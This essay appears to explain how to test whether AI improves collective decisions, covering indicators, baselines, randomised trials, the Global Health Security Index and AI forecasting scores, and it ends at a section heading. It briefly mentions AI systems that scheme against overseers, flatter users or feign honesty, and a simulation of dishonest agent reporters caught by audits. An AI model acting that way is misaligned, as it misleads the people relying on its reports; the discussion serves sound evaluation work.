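# How to tell whether AI is improving collective decisions: forecasting, policy analysis, crisis response and international coordination

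## What civilizational competence means and what could count as evidence of it

Writers on AI risk use the term "civilizational competence" for how well a society's institutions, taken together, notice problems, judge them correctly, decide and act in time. These institutions include governments, courts, scientific bodies, companies, the press, and treaties and organisations between states. Some researchers expect AI systems to raise this competence by forecasting events, analysing policies, speeding up emergency response and helping governments reach agreements. Others expect the same systems to make the world harder to understand and govern. Evidence could in principle settle this disagreement, but it is easy to collect the wrong kind, because an AI system can do its own part of the work well without improving any decisions.

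Suppose a country buys most of its wheat from one supplier. In March, an AI forecasting system puts the probability that the supplier will restrict exports before July at 80 per cent. The ministry of agriculture could fill its silos in April at an extra cost of 10 million, which would avoid 50 million in higher prices if the supplier restricted exports. The forecast goes to the statistics office in a weekly bulletin, but nobody who decides on wheat purchases reads it. The supplier restricts exports in May. The forecast scores well for accuracy, but the country still pays the extra 50 million because the ministry did not buy early.

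### Four links between a forecast and a result

Capability is what the AI system can do, which in this case means giving probabilities that match what happens. Uptake is whether the forecast, warning or analysis reached the people deciding and entered their decision. The third link is the decision itself, which may or may not be better than the counterfactual, the decision the ministry would have made without the AI system. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. The outcome is what then happens to prices, lives or whatever else was at stake. The wheat case failed at uptake. It could as easily have failed at the decision, if the minister had read the bulletin but left the silos empty because the storage cost fell in this year's budget and the price rise in next year's.

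Decisions and outcomes need separate scores because luck affects outcomes. Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the people deciding could know at the time. If the chance of a restriction is 80 per cent, filling the silos costs 10 million and has an expected saving of 40 million, so the ministry should buy. In one such case out of five, no restriction comes, the 10 million is lost, and the newspapers call it waste. A ministry that fills its silos as a favour to a storage company will get credit for foresight if a restriction follows. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions learn and correct themselves when they buy and deploy AI, warns against reading too much into a visible change of course. A government may cancel a deployment or switch supplier without having learned anything, because of a price shock or a budget cut.

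A strong result on capability, such as accurate warnings, is weak evidence that an AI system improves outcomes. Suppose 90 of every 100 warnings are correct, officials read a fifth of the correct ones, half of those they read lead to a better decision, and half of the better decisions lead to a better outcome. Then about 4.5 of every 100 warnings improve an outcome. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% would add less than half a warning to that total, while getting officials to read two fifths of the correct warnings would double it. These figures are invented, and in practice the steps depend on each other, since officials are more likely to read a source that has been right before. But accuracy has the least room to improve in this example, so an evaluator who measured only accuracy would miss the larger possible gains.

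Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that AI tools for epistemics (how people work out what is true) used to be held back by the quality of the underlying models and are now held back more by a lack of development effort. The paper, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says adoption and trust are likely to become key constraints as the systems improve. Another obstacle, according to *The near term potential of AI forecasting*, is that people may not look for information that counts against a strategy they have staked their reputation on. That paper favours publishing forecasts openly, so that officials will come across them through the chatbots they already use.

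Human forecasting is a discouraging precedent. Forecasters have put probabilities on events and kept score for years, but most institutions haven't adopted the practice. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden guesses that the practice, though useful, doesn't help outsiders enough to beat experienced professionals who don't use it, and that professions change their habits slowly. Finnveden expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because people already score AI systems numerically and the systems' other advantages will eventually give institutions a strong reason to switch.

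A failure further down the chain also calls for a different remedy. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) examines whether a group of AI agents that fails at making joint decisions needs a stronger reasoner or a better way to get what its members know into the decision. The wheat ministry needed a better way to get the forecast into its decision, because the bulletin went to an address nobody read and a more accurate one would have gone unread too.

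### Who uses the term, and what they count as part of it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term most narrowly and exactly. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith 2025) deals only with the risk that humanity loses control of advanced AI. The difficulty of preventing this depends on technical facts that nobody can choose, such as which training methods produce systems that scheme against their overseers. Carlsmith calls a complete set of those facts a "problem profile". A civilization's competence is the range of problem profiles on which it would keep control, even if it had to give up some of the benefits of AI to do so. The overall chance of success is the chance of facing each profile multiplied by the chance of keeping control under it, summed over all possible profiles. Competence affects only the chance of keeping control under a given profile.

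This account focuses on three abilities: making more capable systems safe, judging how dangerous the next step would be, and holding back when it is too dangerous. Carlsmith uses the term "backdrop capacity" for the broader conditions that support them, including wealth and health, the quality of public discussion and forecasting, the trustworthiness of government and courts, and the ability to coordinate and settle conflicts. Most of what an evaluator can measure today belongs to this backdrop. *AI for AI safety* describes the backdrop's influence on the risk of losing control as diffuse, which limits what these measurements can prove. For example, a ministry's improved wheat price forecasts do not show that it would recognise a dangerous AI system.

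Longterm Wiki's *Civilizational Competence* uses the term more broadly, for humanity's collective ability to get through the AI transition, and divides it into governance, knowledge and adaptability. *Adaptability (Civ. Competence)* describes adaptability as the speed at which a society can change its institutions, economy and social arrangements to cope with fast-moving technology while still functioning. The division is rough but usable. Forecasting mainly concerns knowledge, while policy analysis concerns both knowledge and governance. Crisis response tests adaptability, and international coordination tests governance where no government is in charge.

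Civilizational competence can't be reduced to a single score, and *Who Can Change Course?* gives a good reason not to try. Its concept of "collective learning capacity" covers whether connected institutions can recognise, keep and share relevant knowledge, protect people who raise serious objections, authorise a correction, and preserve a workable alternative to their current course. This capacity varies by field and level of government, so a state may track epidemics well but negotiate badly. Any assessment therefore has to name the decision, sector and institutions it covers. The evidence has to come from indicators, meaning things that someone can observe and score and that should change if collective decisions improve, and each indicator is evidence only about its own domain.

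### Better than before, or keeping up

Absolute competence has risen if institutions make better decisions than they used to. Relative competence has risen only if they have also improved faster than their problems have grown, including problems that AI itself makes faster or harder. Absolute competence can therefore rise while relative competence falls. Suppose a health agency needs 60 days to get from the first sign of a new pathogen to a working response, and AI assistance cuts this to 40. A before-and-after comparison will show that response time fell by a third. But if the time before an outbreak gets out of control has shrunk from 90 days to 30 over the same years, because AI has made dangerous pathogens easier to engineer, the agency has gone from responding 30 days before that point to responding 10 days after it.

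In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. (An intelligence explosion is a burst of very fast progress that begins once AI systems can do AI research themselves.) The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. If everything sped up equally, including people's thinking, history would run the same course. They worry that technology would speed up while people, terms of office and committee calendars would not, which they compare to living through the century at its normal pace but awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which in 2020 held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because it has to give at least 15 days'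 public notice of such meetings.

The two authors think it likely that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Their distinction is useful even if that forecast is wrong, because it applies to any speed-up that affects problems before it affects institutions. Finnveden gives some reasons to expect that order. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* separates AI that helps people understand the world from AI that helps them build new technology, and notes that building usually has quicker and clearer feedback, suits precise mathematical models, breaks more easily into separate parts and is less political. All four make building easier to automate. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden leaves open whether AI's ability to analyse the hard questions will arrive before or after the abilities that cause them.

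Relative competence can also improve when the problem grows more slowly. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI labour makes AI more capable and one in which it makes AI safer and better governed, and says the second can keep up by either outpacing the first or restraining it. A treaty that slowed a dangerous line of research would raise relative competence even if no ministry made decisions any faster. Measuring relative competence therefore requires data on the problem as well as on the response.

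### The argument that the evidence would inform

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject a view they say is common among people who expect AI far more capable than humans, which is that everything depends on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). On this view, humanity loses control for good if alignment fails, and if it succeeds, AI will help solve whatever problems remain. There are many of these, including new weapons, seizures of power by small groups, the legal standing of digital minds and claims to resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that some will arrive before AI is good enough to help with them, and that some solutions will only be possible for a limited time. Rivals might agree to share power while neither knows who will win, but the winner would have no reason to agree afterwards. How much today's AI improves collective decisions bears on this dispute,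 though imperfectly. Clear gains would lend some support to leaving later problems to future institutions, which would be better advised. If AI becomes more capable but decisions don't improve, that would suggest that the institutions are the obstacle and that more of the same assistance may not help.

Finnveden's hopeful case in *Project ideas* rests on three mechanisms. With progress on alignment, developers might make AI systems more reliably honest than people usually are. Cheap cognitive labour would allow investigations thorough enough to produce overwhelming evidence on questions that are now contested. And because experimenters can control what an AI system has seen, they can test it on questions whose answers it has not seen and learn which ways of reasoning work. Finnveden thinks the stakes are large, attributing most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors" by powerful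 people who do not want one but underestimate the danger. If people held well-calibrated beliefs about that danger, Finnveden's probability of a takeover would fall by more than half.

Forethought adds that gains could compound, because people with good reasoning tools are better at recognising which further tools are good. It cites the Scientific Revolution as a precedent. The process can also run in reverse, as when a cult cuts its members off from anyone who might correct them, and Forethought thinks AI could lead in either direction. Some experimental evidence supports the hopeful one. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. That work measured private beliefs, which are still two steps removed from public decisions.

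The boldest claim is that AI advisors could help people coordinate to stop a dangerous intelligence explosion. Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* argues that this could happen if people consult and trust the advisors, the advisors deserve that trust because their methods find the truth, and the methods are common enough that different advisors and their users can rely on each other's reasoning. If an intelligence explosion is dangerous, such advisors would all warn against it. Everyone would know that others had heard the same warning, which could turn private worries into a shared demand to stop. Governments with equally good advice would also be less likely to blunder into conflict. Goldhaber then gives reasons for doubt. Advisors may flatter users' existing beliefs or carry their developers' biases. People may be unable to check that the advice is wise, or to tell honest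 systems from those that only advertise honesty. They may also gradually hand over their decisions. Finally, trustworthy advisors may take longer to build than clever ones, which is again a problem of relative competence.

The most important worry for measurement is whether judgements can be checked. Many policy judgements never can be, even though forecasts can be checked on a known date. Forethought's writers fear "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth in ways nobody detects, and they consider forecasting one of the areas least exposed to it. The best evidence will therefore come from one of the areas where this risk is lowest. Finnveden hopes that methods proven on questions with answers will carry over to questions without them. They may, but a good forecasting record does not test that. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic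 Agents* (2026) even presents as an opportunity the possibility that model inferences could take over the role of observation in science and policy making. That would also remove some of the observations people could use to check the models.

Collective decisions may also be bad for reasons other than ignorance. Finnveden's "unforced errors" are mistakes, which better information corrects. But Finnveden also concedes that political and self-serving incentives already distort what people believe and will not go away by themselves. Carlsmith remarks, about a global pause in AI development, that if political will is the main thing missing, it is unclear how much AI labour alone would help. Evidence on this disagreement could come from what officials do when they receive good analysis but dislike its conclusion.

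AI may also worsen the conditions in which people make decisions. Forethought expects a faster and more complicated world, a flood of plausible but wrong material in fields where checking is hard, and propaganda tailored to its readers. It also warns that a mediocre tool that wins early trust may be hard to replace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve reasoning overall, but they think people who know that a machine can argue well for anything may stop listening to arguments, including sound ones. That would weaken uptake just as capability improved.

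In statistics on AI use, productivity gains and reliance can both look like rising competence. A productivity gain is more output, or the same output in less time, whether or not decisions improve. For example, a ministry might issue forty briefings a month instead of ten and still make the same choices. Reliance means acting on AI output without reaching the same conclusion independently. It is warranted when the output is reliable and someone would catch its failures. Otherwise, it can leave many offices sharing one model's errors and out of practice at spotting them.

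## Designing the test: indicators, baselines and comparison groups

A test of whether AI improves collective decisions has to distinguish better decisions from more activity, good luck and changes that would have happened anyway. An evaluator can do much of this before any results come in by making six choices in order: which decision to study, which link between capability and outcome to measure, which earlier record to use as a baseline, what to compare with, how to score, and how to interpret each possible result. This section uses the wheat ministry as its example again.

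### Six choices to make before the results

The test needs a decision that recurs, because nobody can tell skill from luck in a single case, such as one treaty or one pandemic. The ministry decides every month whether to buy wheat early, but that gives only twelve comparable decisions a year. If half of a ministry's decisions are good without AI and 60% are good with it, an evaluator needs nearly 400 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One ministry would take more than sixty years to make that many. Thirty-odd ministries with AI and thirty-odd without could do it in one year if their decisions were all independent. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because decisions by the same ministry resemble each other.

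The evaluator must next choose which link between forecast and outcome to measure. Accuracy is the easiest to measure but is the weakest evidence about outcomes. Purchasing memos and minutes can show uptake. The wheat case shows how to measure the decision itself. Buying early costs a fifth of what it saves if there is a restriction, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a restriction is above 20%. The evaluator can count the months in which the ministry bought early when the chance was above 20% or held back when it was below. If the probability comes from the AI system that advises the ministry, a ministry that follows every recommendation will score perfectly even when the system is wrong, and the indicator will measure reliance on the system. The evaluator can avoid this by using probabilities from a panel of forecasters who never see the system's output.

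The baseline could be ten years of wheat purchases and export restrictions. It should end before staff had access to AI, which may be well before the ministry officially adopted it, since people use chatbots at work without telling anyone. The evaluator also has to check that the same things were counted throughout. If AI helps a health agency find outbreaks it used to miss, recorded outbreaks go up and the agency appears to be doing worse.

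An evaluator needs a comparison group as well as a baseline from earlier years, because the baseline alone cannot show what would have happened without AI. For example, forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, from before and after the release of ChatGPT will differ partly because the questions and the forecasters have changed. Each way of building a comparison group has its own weakness, and the choice usually depends on what the institution will allow.

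The scoring rule should specify the measure, such as the Brier score for probabilities or a written rubric for policy papers. It should also specify the date counting stops, how missing data will be treated and who will do the grading. Any of these choices can reverse a result.

Last, the evaluator writes down how likely each result would be if competence were rising and how likely if it were not. Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief that it is rising, and a survey finds that most officials think AI has improved their decisions. Say this result has a probability of 0.6 if competence is rising and 0.5 if it is not, since officials might well answer the same way if AI had only saved them time. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

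0.30 × 0.6 / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.53 ≈ 34%

Now suppose instead that ministries with AI made more good decisions than ministries without it, according to graders who did not know which were which. Say this also has a probability of 0.6 if competence is rising, but only 0.1 if it is not:

0.30 × 0.6 / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

If competence is rising, a favourable survey and a favourable blind comparison are equally likely. The blind comparison is much stronger evidence because a favourable result would rarely appear otherwise. An unfavourable result is also more informative, lowering the estimated probability that competence is rising from 30% to 16%, while a disappointing survey lowers it only to 26%. About ten independent surveys would carry as much weight as one blind comparison, but ten surveys of the same officials are far from independent. All these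 probabilities are invented, and real ones will be rough guesses, but writing them down early stops people from deciding afterwards that they had expected whatever happened.

### What makes an indicator good

A good indicator can be checked against facts. For example, people who disagree about much else can agree on whether a supplier restricted exports before July. "Strategic coherence" can't be checked this way, so its score depends on who gives it. Evaluators can still have people grade such qualities, but they should treat the results as weaker evidence.

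The test also needs a baseline measured in the same way as the later results. If an agency starts recording its response times only on the day it installs an AI system, it won't be able to tell whether the system made it faster.

A good indicator is also hard to game, because people will try to raise any number that affects their budget. An office judged by how many warnings it issues will issue more of them. One judged on accuracy can stick to easy questions, such as whether a stable government will last another week, and one judged on speed can react to every rumour. To limit this, someone outside the office should choose the questions, and the evaluator should also score whatever the office might sacrifice to improve the main indicator. For example, an evaluator who measures speed should also count false alarms.

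The AI system under test should not do the scoring. A model that misreads an export licence when it drafts advice will probably misread it again when it grades that advice. A model from another developer is a better grader, but it is still unreliable if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. If AI grading is the only affordable option, people should grade a random sample of the same cases to measure how far the AI and human scores differ.

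### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index came into use before anyone had agreed how to check its scores. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019, at about the time the COVID-19 virus began to circulate. They used public documents to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

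*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared these scores with how 36 members of the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, were performing in the pandemic. It ranked the countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests as of 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand, joint 35th in the world on the index, came first. Across the 36 countries, those placed higher on the index tended to perform worse (a rank correlation of −0.41).

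Another problem was that their scoring rule gave a quarter of the weight to the recovery rate, which was recoveries divided by cases. New Zealand's rate was 124%, which is impossible, and Norway's was 0.4%, although Norway had 43 deaths per million people compared with Britain's 495. These figures must reflect how countries recorded recoveries, and Norway's low rate pushed it down to 26th place.

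The index's agreement with another index also didn't mean that it could predict deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index with the World Health Organization's own assessment of countries' health preparedness. The two correlated strongly (0.82), but both correlated only weakly with deaths per million by July 2020 (0.31 and 0.37), and in the wrong direction, as countries that scored as better prepared tended to have more deaths.

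Much of this depended on when deaths were measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries through the pandemic. In July 2020 the correlation between index score and COVID-19 death rate was +0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021 and −0.71 by the end of 2021. Between July 2020 and July 2021, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia went from having some of the lowest death rates to some of the highest. A study using the same index and countries would therefore have reached opposite conclusions in mid-2020 and at the end of 2021.

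Differences in counting also affected the comparison, because countries with good laboratories and registries record more of their deaths. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, each 10% step up the index was associated with a reported death rate 1.03 times as high 300 days after a country's first case. Correcting for unreported deaths lowered that factor to 0.93, and then adjusting for the population's age lowered it to 0.90. Only the last value suggested a protective effect. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, which compared the ratio of deaths to recoveries in the first wave across 85 countries. The simple correlation made high-scoring countries look worse, but most of the effect disappeared once the analysis included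 the population's age and the date the epidemic arrived.

The main defence of the index came from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times), a measure that doesn't depend on anyone diagnosing COVID-19. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each of its age groups had died at the American rate. Across 183 countries, the correlation between index score and mortality was +0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. The negative correlation remained after they also adjusted for national income.

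The relationship appeared with excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research institute, but disappeared with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. For countries that score below 40 on the index, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the World Health Organization's. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that the other two models rely too heavily on official counts, which miss many deaths in poorer countries. That may be right, but their defence of the index then depends on estimates of deaths that were never counted. Three of the eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index.

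Wealth is the rival explanation that is hardest to rule out. In Goldschmidt's 20 countries, income per head predicted excess mortality in July 2021 as well as the index did (−0.71 against −0.69), and it takes far less work to compile. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined 59 countries and found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they separated advanced from emerging economies, the relationship weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant within either group. Smaller groups make significance harder to reach, so this doesn't prove that the index is useless among similar countries. Still, it fits the results in Ledesma and colleagues, where mortality had a correlation of −0.60 with the score for government effectiveness but only −0.03 with the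 score for emergency response operations. The index seems to be a better measure of how well a country works in general than of how ready it is for an epidemic.

*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at mortality. Seven linked higher index scores to higher mortality, three linked them to lower mortality and three found no link. (One study counts twice because its result changed sign during the pandemic.) Researchers could get any of these three results depending on which date, death count and adjustments they chose, and nobody had fixed those choices in 2019.

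PHCC, a public health communication centre in New Zealand, reports an independent validation of the GHS Index on earlier data, in which the share of deaths from communicable disease was 4.8% lower for each additional ten points on the index. But people in rich countries die of infections less often anyway, so an index of wealth would pass that check too. In the terms of the Bayesian example, the result is about as likely whether or not the index measures preparedness. Once the pandemic had provided a test, the GHS Index team studied whether the 2019 edition had contained the right information.

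Ledesma and colleagues say that the index was meant as an inventory of resources and plans, not a prediction of how countries would respond. That is a fair defence of an inventory, but not of a ranking that people read as a forecast. A table ranking countries by AI strategies adopted, officials trained and licences bought would invite the same misreading. Its compilers could prevent some of that misreading if, before publication, they named an outcome, a date and a rival predictor such as income per head, and said how much better than the rival their index has to predict the outcome.

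### Measuring a group's ability directly

An evaluator can test how well a group solves problems instead of listing what the group possesses. In 2010, Woolley and colleagues gave groups a varied set of tasks and found that those that did well on one tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which they called c for collective intelligence, explained 30–40% of the differences in group performance, according to the literature review *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012). *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) cites a figure of 43% from later work. The factor is the group counterpart of the general intelligence factor that psychologists extract from individual test scores.

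If c exists and is stable, an evaluator could measure it in similar groups with and without AI assistance. *Superminds Test* (2026) applies the approach to societies of AI agents, using structured tasks that isolate different levels of group ability.

Researchers disagree about what c measures. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) reports that c is not strongly correlated with the average or highest intelligence of a group's members. It rises with their average social sensitivity, how equally they share the conversation, and the proportion of women. This suggests that c comes from how people work together. Woodley and Bell (2011) objected that c could largely be a general factor of personality appearing at the group level. *Collective Intelligence in Humans* also lists average intelligence among the things c depends on, which seems to conflict with Cui and Yasseri's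 summary. Better meeting rules or an AI moderator might raise c if it comes mostly from interaction, but would do little if it depends mostly on who the members are.

Even on the favourable figures, the single factor explains less than half of the variation between groups, so a group with a high c may still be bad at the one task that matters. If groups also have a chatbot that can solve the test tasks by itself, every group that copies its answers will score well, and the test will measure the chatbot's ability rather than the group's. The test would have to include some tasks that the AI cannot do alone, such as drawing out what a quiet member knows.

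### Attributing a change to AI

Even a good indicator can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The strongest way to test whether AI caused the rise is to randomise access, giving the AI system to some offices, teams or cases chosen by lot and not to the rest. On average, the two groups then differ only in access, so if their decisions later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is the effect of access.

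Randomising access to AI has three weaknesses. Officials in the control group can use a public chatbot, in which case the trial compares more AI with less AI and understates the effect. There are also few institutions of any one kind to randomise, and none will agree to face an emergency without its best tools. The third weakness is specific to collective decisions. Suppose ten ministries out of a hundred get an accurate forecast that wheat prices will jump in June, and save money by buying in April. If all hundred get the same forecast and buy in the same week, the price jumps in April instead, and the savings may disappear. A trial that compares one ministry with another can't detect this, because it measures the effect of having AI when others don't.

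Randomised invitation is more acceptable to institutions that won't withhold a tool. Anyone may use the system, but the evaluator picks offices at random for training, reminders or a free licence. Suppose 60% of invited offices and 20% of the others use it, and 54% of decisions are good in the invited offices against 50% elsewhere. The invitation raised the share of good decisions by 4 percentage points and the share of offices using the system by 40, so the estimated effect of using the system is 4 / 0.4, or 10 points.

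That last step assumes that the invitation affects decisions only by getting people to use the system. If the training day also taught officials to think in probabilities, part of the 10 points comes from the training. The estimate also applies only to offices that an invitation would persuade to use AI, not to those that would use it anyway or never would. When the invitation persuades few offices, the divisor is small and the estimate is very uncertain.

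Many governments introduce a system in one region after another. Evaluators can then compare early regions with later ones, even without random assignment, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose emergency centres in the north get an AI dispatcher in January and those in the south get it in July. Over the first half of the year, the share of calls handled on time rises from 70% to 82% in the north and from 65% to 72% in the south. The estimated effect is the north's gain minus the south's, 12 − 7 = 5 percentage points.

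The calculation assumes that the north would also have gained 7 points without AI. That assumption is wrong if the government started with the north because its managers were ambitious and already improving things. The evaluator can check whether the two regions moved together in earlier years, but a shared trend would support the assumption without proving it. After July, both regions have AI. If the north is still improving as it learns to use the system, using it as the baseline will make the effect in the south look too small or even negative. More than with older technologies, the developer may also replace the model between the two rollouts, so that the south receives a different product under the same name.

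If AI has already been rolled out, evaluators can still use blind rescoring to compare archived decisions from before and after its arrival. Graders read the decisions with dates and names removed and score them all by one standard. This avoids two common errors, graders finding the improvement they expect and standards drifting from year to year. The graders should see only what the officials could have known at the time, because people who know how a crisis ended judge the decision by its outcome.

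Blind rescoring alone is still a before-and-after comparison, so a new minister or a larger budget could explain the change. Graders may also recognise AI-assisted prose and reward its fluency. A variant gives old cases to AI-assisted teams and compares their choices with the original ones. The main risk is leakage. The model's training data may include accounts of what happened, so advice to close the borders in a case file from January 2020 is not evidence of foresight. A rerun also doesn't test uptake, because nobody in it has to defend the choice to a cabinet.

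### Finding the part that made the difference

Even if the evaluator is confident that decisions improved after the ministry adopted an AI forecasting procedure, the forecasts may not be the cause. The procedure also gave officials a fixed weekly meeting and a one-page summary, and either might have helped without AI.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, which Zhengye Han of New York University published in August 2026, offers a control for this, worked out on groups of AI agents. An "institution" here is a set of rules about who sees which information, which reports count as evidence, how the group keeps its shared record current, and what the final decision-maker receives. Han runs each procedure once with an informative signal and once with the same steps but a broken signal:

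Γ = τ⁺ − τ⁻

Here τ⁺ is the gain from the procedure when its signal works, and τ⁻ is the gain when the signal is broken. Only the difference, Γ, counts as evidence for the claimed mechanism. For the ministry, an evaluator could run archived cases with the real forecasts and then with forecasts shuffled between months. If decisions improve by 12 points with the real forecasts and 9 with the shuffled ones, Γ is 3 points, and most of the improvement came from the meeting and the summary.

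The experiments also compare a better procedure with a stronger model. In one, a group of agents had to use sixteen clue cards to pick the right answer out of twelve, and no agent held enough cards to work it out alone. With good rules for pooling the cards, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 58 percentage points higher than a 70-billion-parameter model that made the same number of calls without those rules. Accuracy rose with the share of decisive clues that reached the shared record, from 26% when few did to 96% when most did and 100% when all did. Human groups also have trouble pooling information, according to a review of 65 studies that the paper cites. They spend more time on what everyone already knows than on what only one member knows, and often miss the answer as a result.

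Checking reports before accepting them also helped. When several agents repeated the same wrong cue, voting and debate preserved the error, and a rule that compared each claim with its source beat the larger model by 68 points. In a simulation with dishonest reporters, auditing 10% of reports raised accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, a better result than raising the agents' ability to the next level. Even severe penalties had no effect when auditors could not recognise false reports.

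Other results counted against institutions. Han gave the raw information to three more capable models to see whether they could do the institution's work themselves. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the institution's signal added nothing in any of the three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro could partly replace the signal, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot from it. A procedure that helps this year may therefore be redundant with next year's model, so evaluators should repeat the test when the model changes. In another experiment, a better method of finding evidence retrieved more of the relevant passages but did not clearly increase the number of correct answers. As with the unread wheat bulletin, making information available did not ensure that it improved decisions.

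Most of these tasks are artificial and the agents are language models, so the percentages do not apply to ministries. The dishonest reporters existed only in simulation. When Han gave real language models the chance to misreport, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

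## Scoring AI forecasts against people and markets

Testing whether an AI system forecasts well requires a scoring rule, questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and another forecaster to compare the system with. Most of the disagreement in 2026 has been about the comparison.

### The Brier score and calibration

Suppose an AI system gives an 80% chance that the wheat supplier will restrict exports before July, and a 30% chance that drought will ruin the country's own harvest. The supplier does restrict exports before July, and drought does not ruin the harvest. The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Here the squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the score is 0.065. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the system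 had given the export restriction only a 10% chance, the squared gap for that question would have been 0.81.

The rule also rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Forecasting 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30, which is worse.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Good forecasting requires calibration, but calibration alone is not difficult to achieve. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 33% of the yes/no questions in a contest between forecasting bots in early 2026 resolved as yes. A bot that answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.22. But its forecasts would have been uninformative because they lacked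 discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. In a similar contest in late 2024, Metaculus found that its professional forecasters and the best bot were both well calibrated, but the professionals won because they discriminated better.

A Brier score means little without a reference forecaster, because questions differ so much in difficulty. A score of 0.065 would be exceptionally good for forecasts of whether share prices will rise next month, but poor for forecasts of whether stable governments will last another week, because anyone can say 99% and nearly always be right. The reference can be an expert, a crowd or the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays a dollar and trades at 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%.

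### How ForecastBench makes the comparison

The best-known claim that AI has caught up with expert forecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. Superforecasters are people who have ranked among the most accurate forecasters in tournaments. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that models cannot have learned the answers in training because the questions are about events that have not happened yet.

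Half of the score comes from dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half comes from market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often require judgement about one-off events, while a model can answer many dataset questions by looking up a long series of past values.

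The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and AI systems have since answered others, so ForecastBench has to adjust scores for question difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis with public code, explains how this works for market questions. The benchmark takes a forecaster's squared error on each question and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. If a forecaster says 80%, the market price is 70% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

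Without the adjustment, the superforecasters would appear to do worse than the market, even though they did better on the same questions. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. The market's average across all the benchmark's market questions was lower, at 0.077.

ForecastBench then converts the result to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is what a forecaster would get by always answering 50%:

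Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

Here d is the forecaster's average adjusted score and C is the market's average squared error over the whole pool of questions. For the superforecasters, d is −0.0173 and C is 0.0769, which gives 75.6.

Index values from different months are not comparable because C changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The later questions were harder for the market, so C rose.

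### The parity claim and the objections to it

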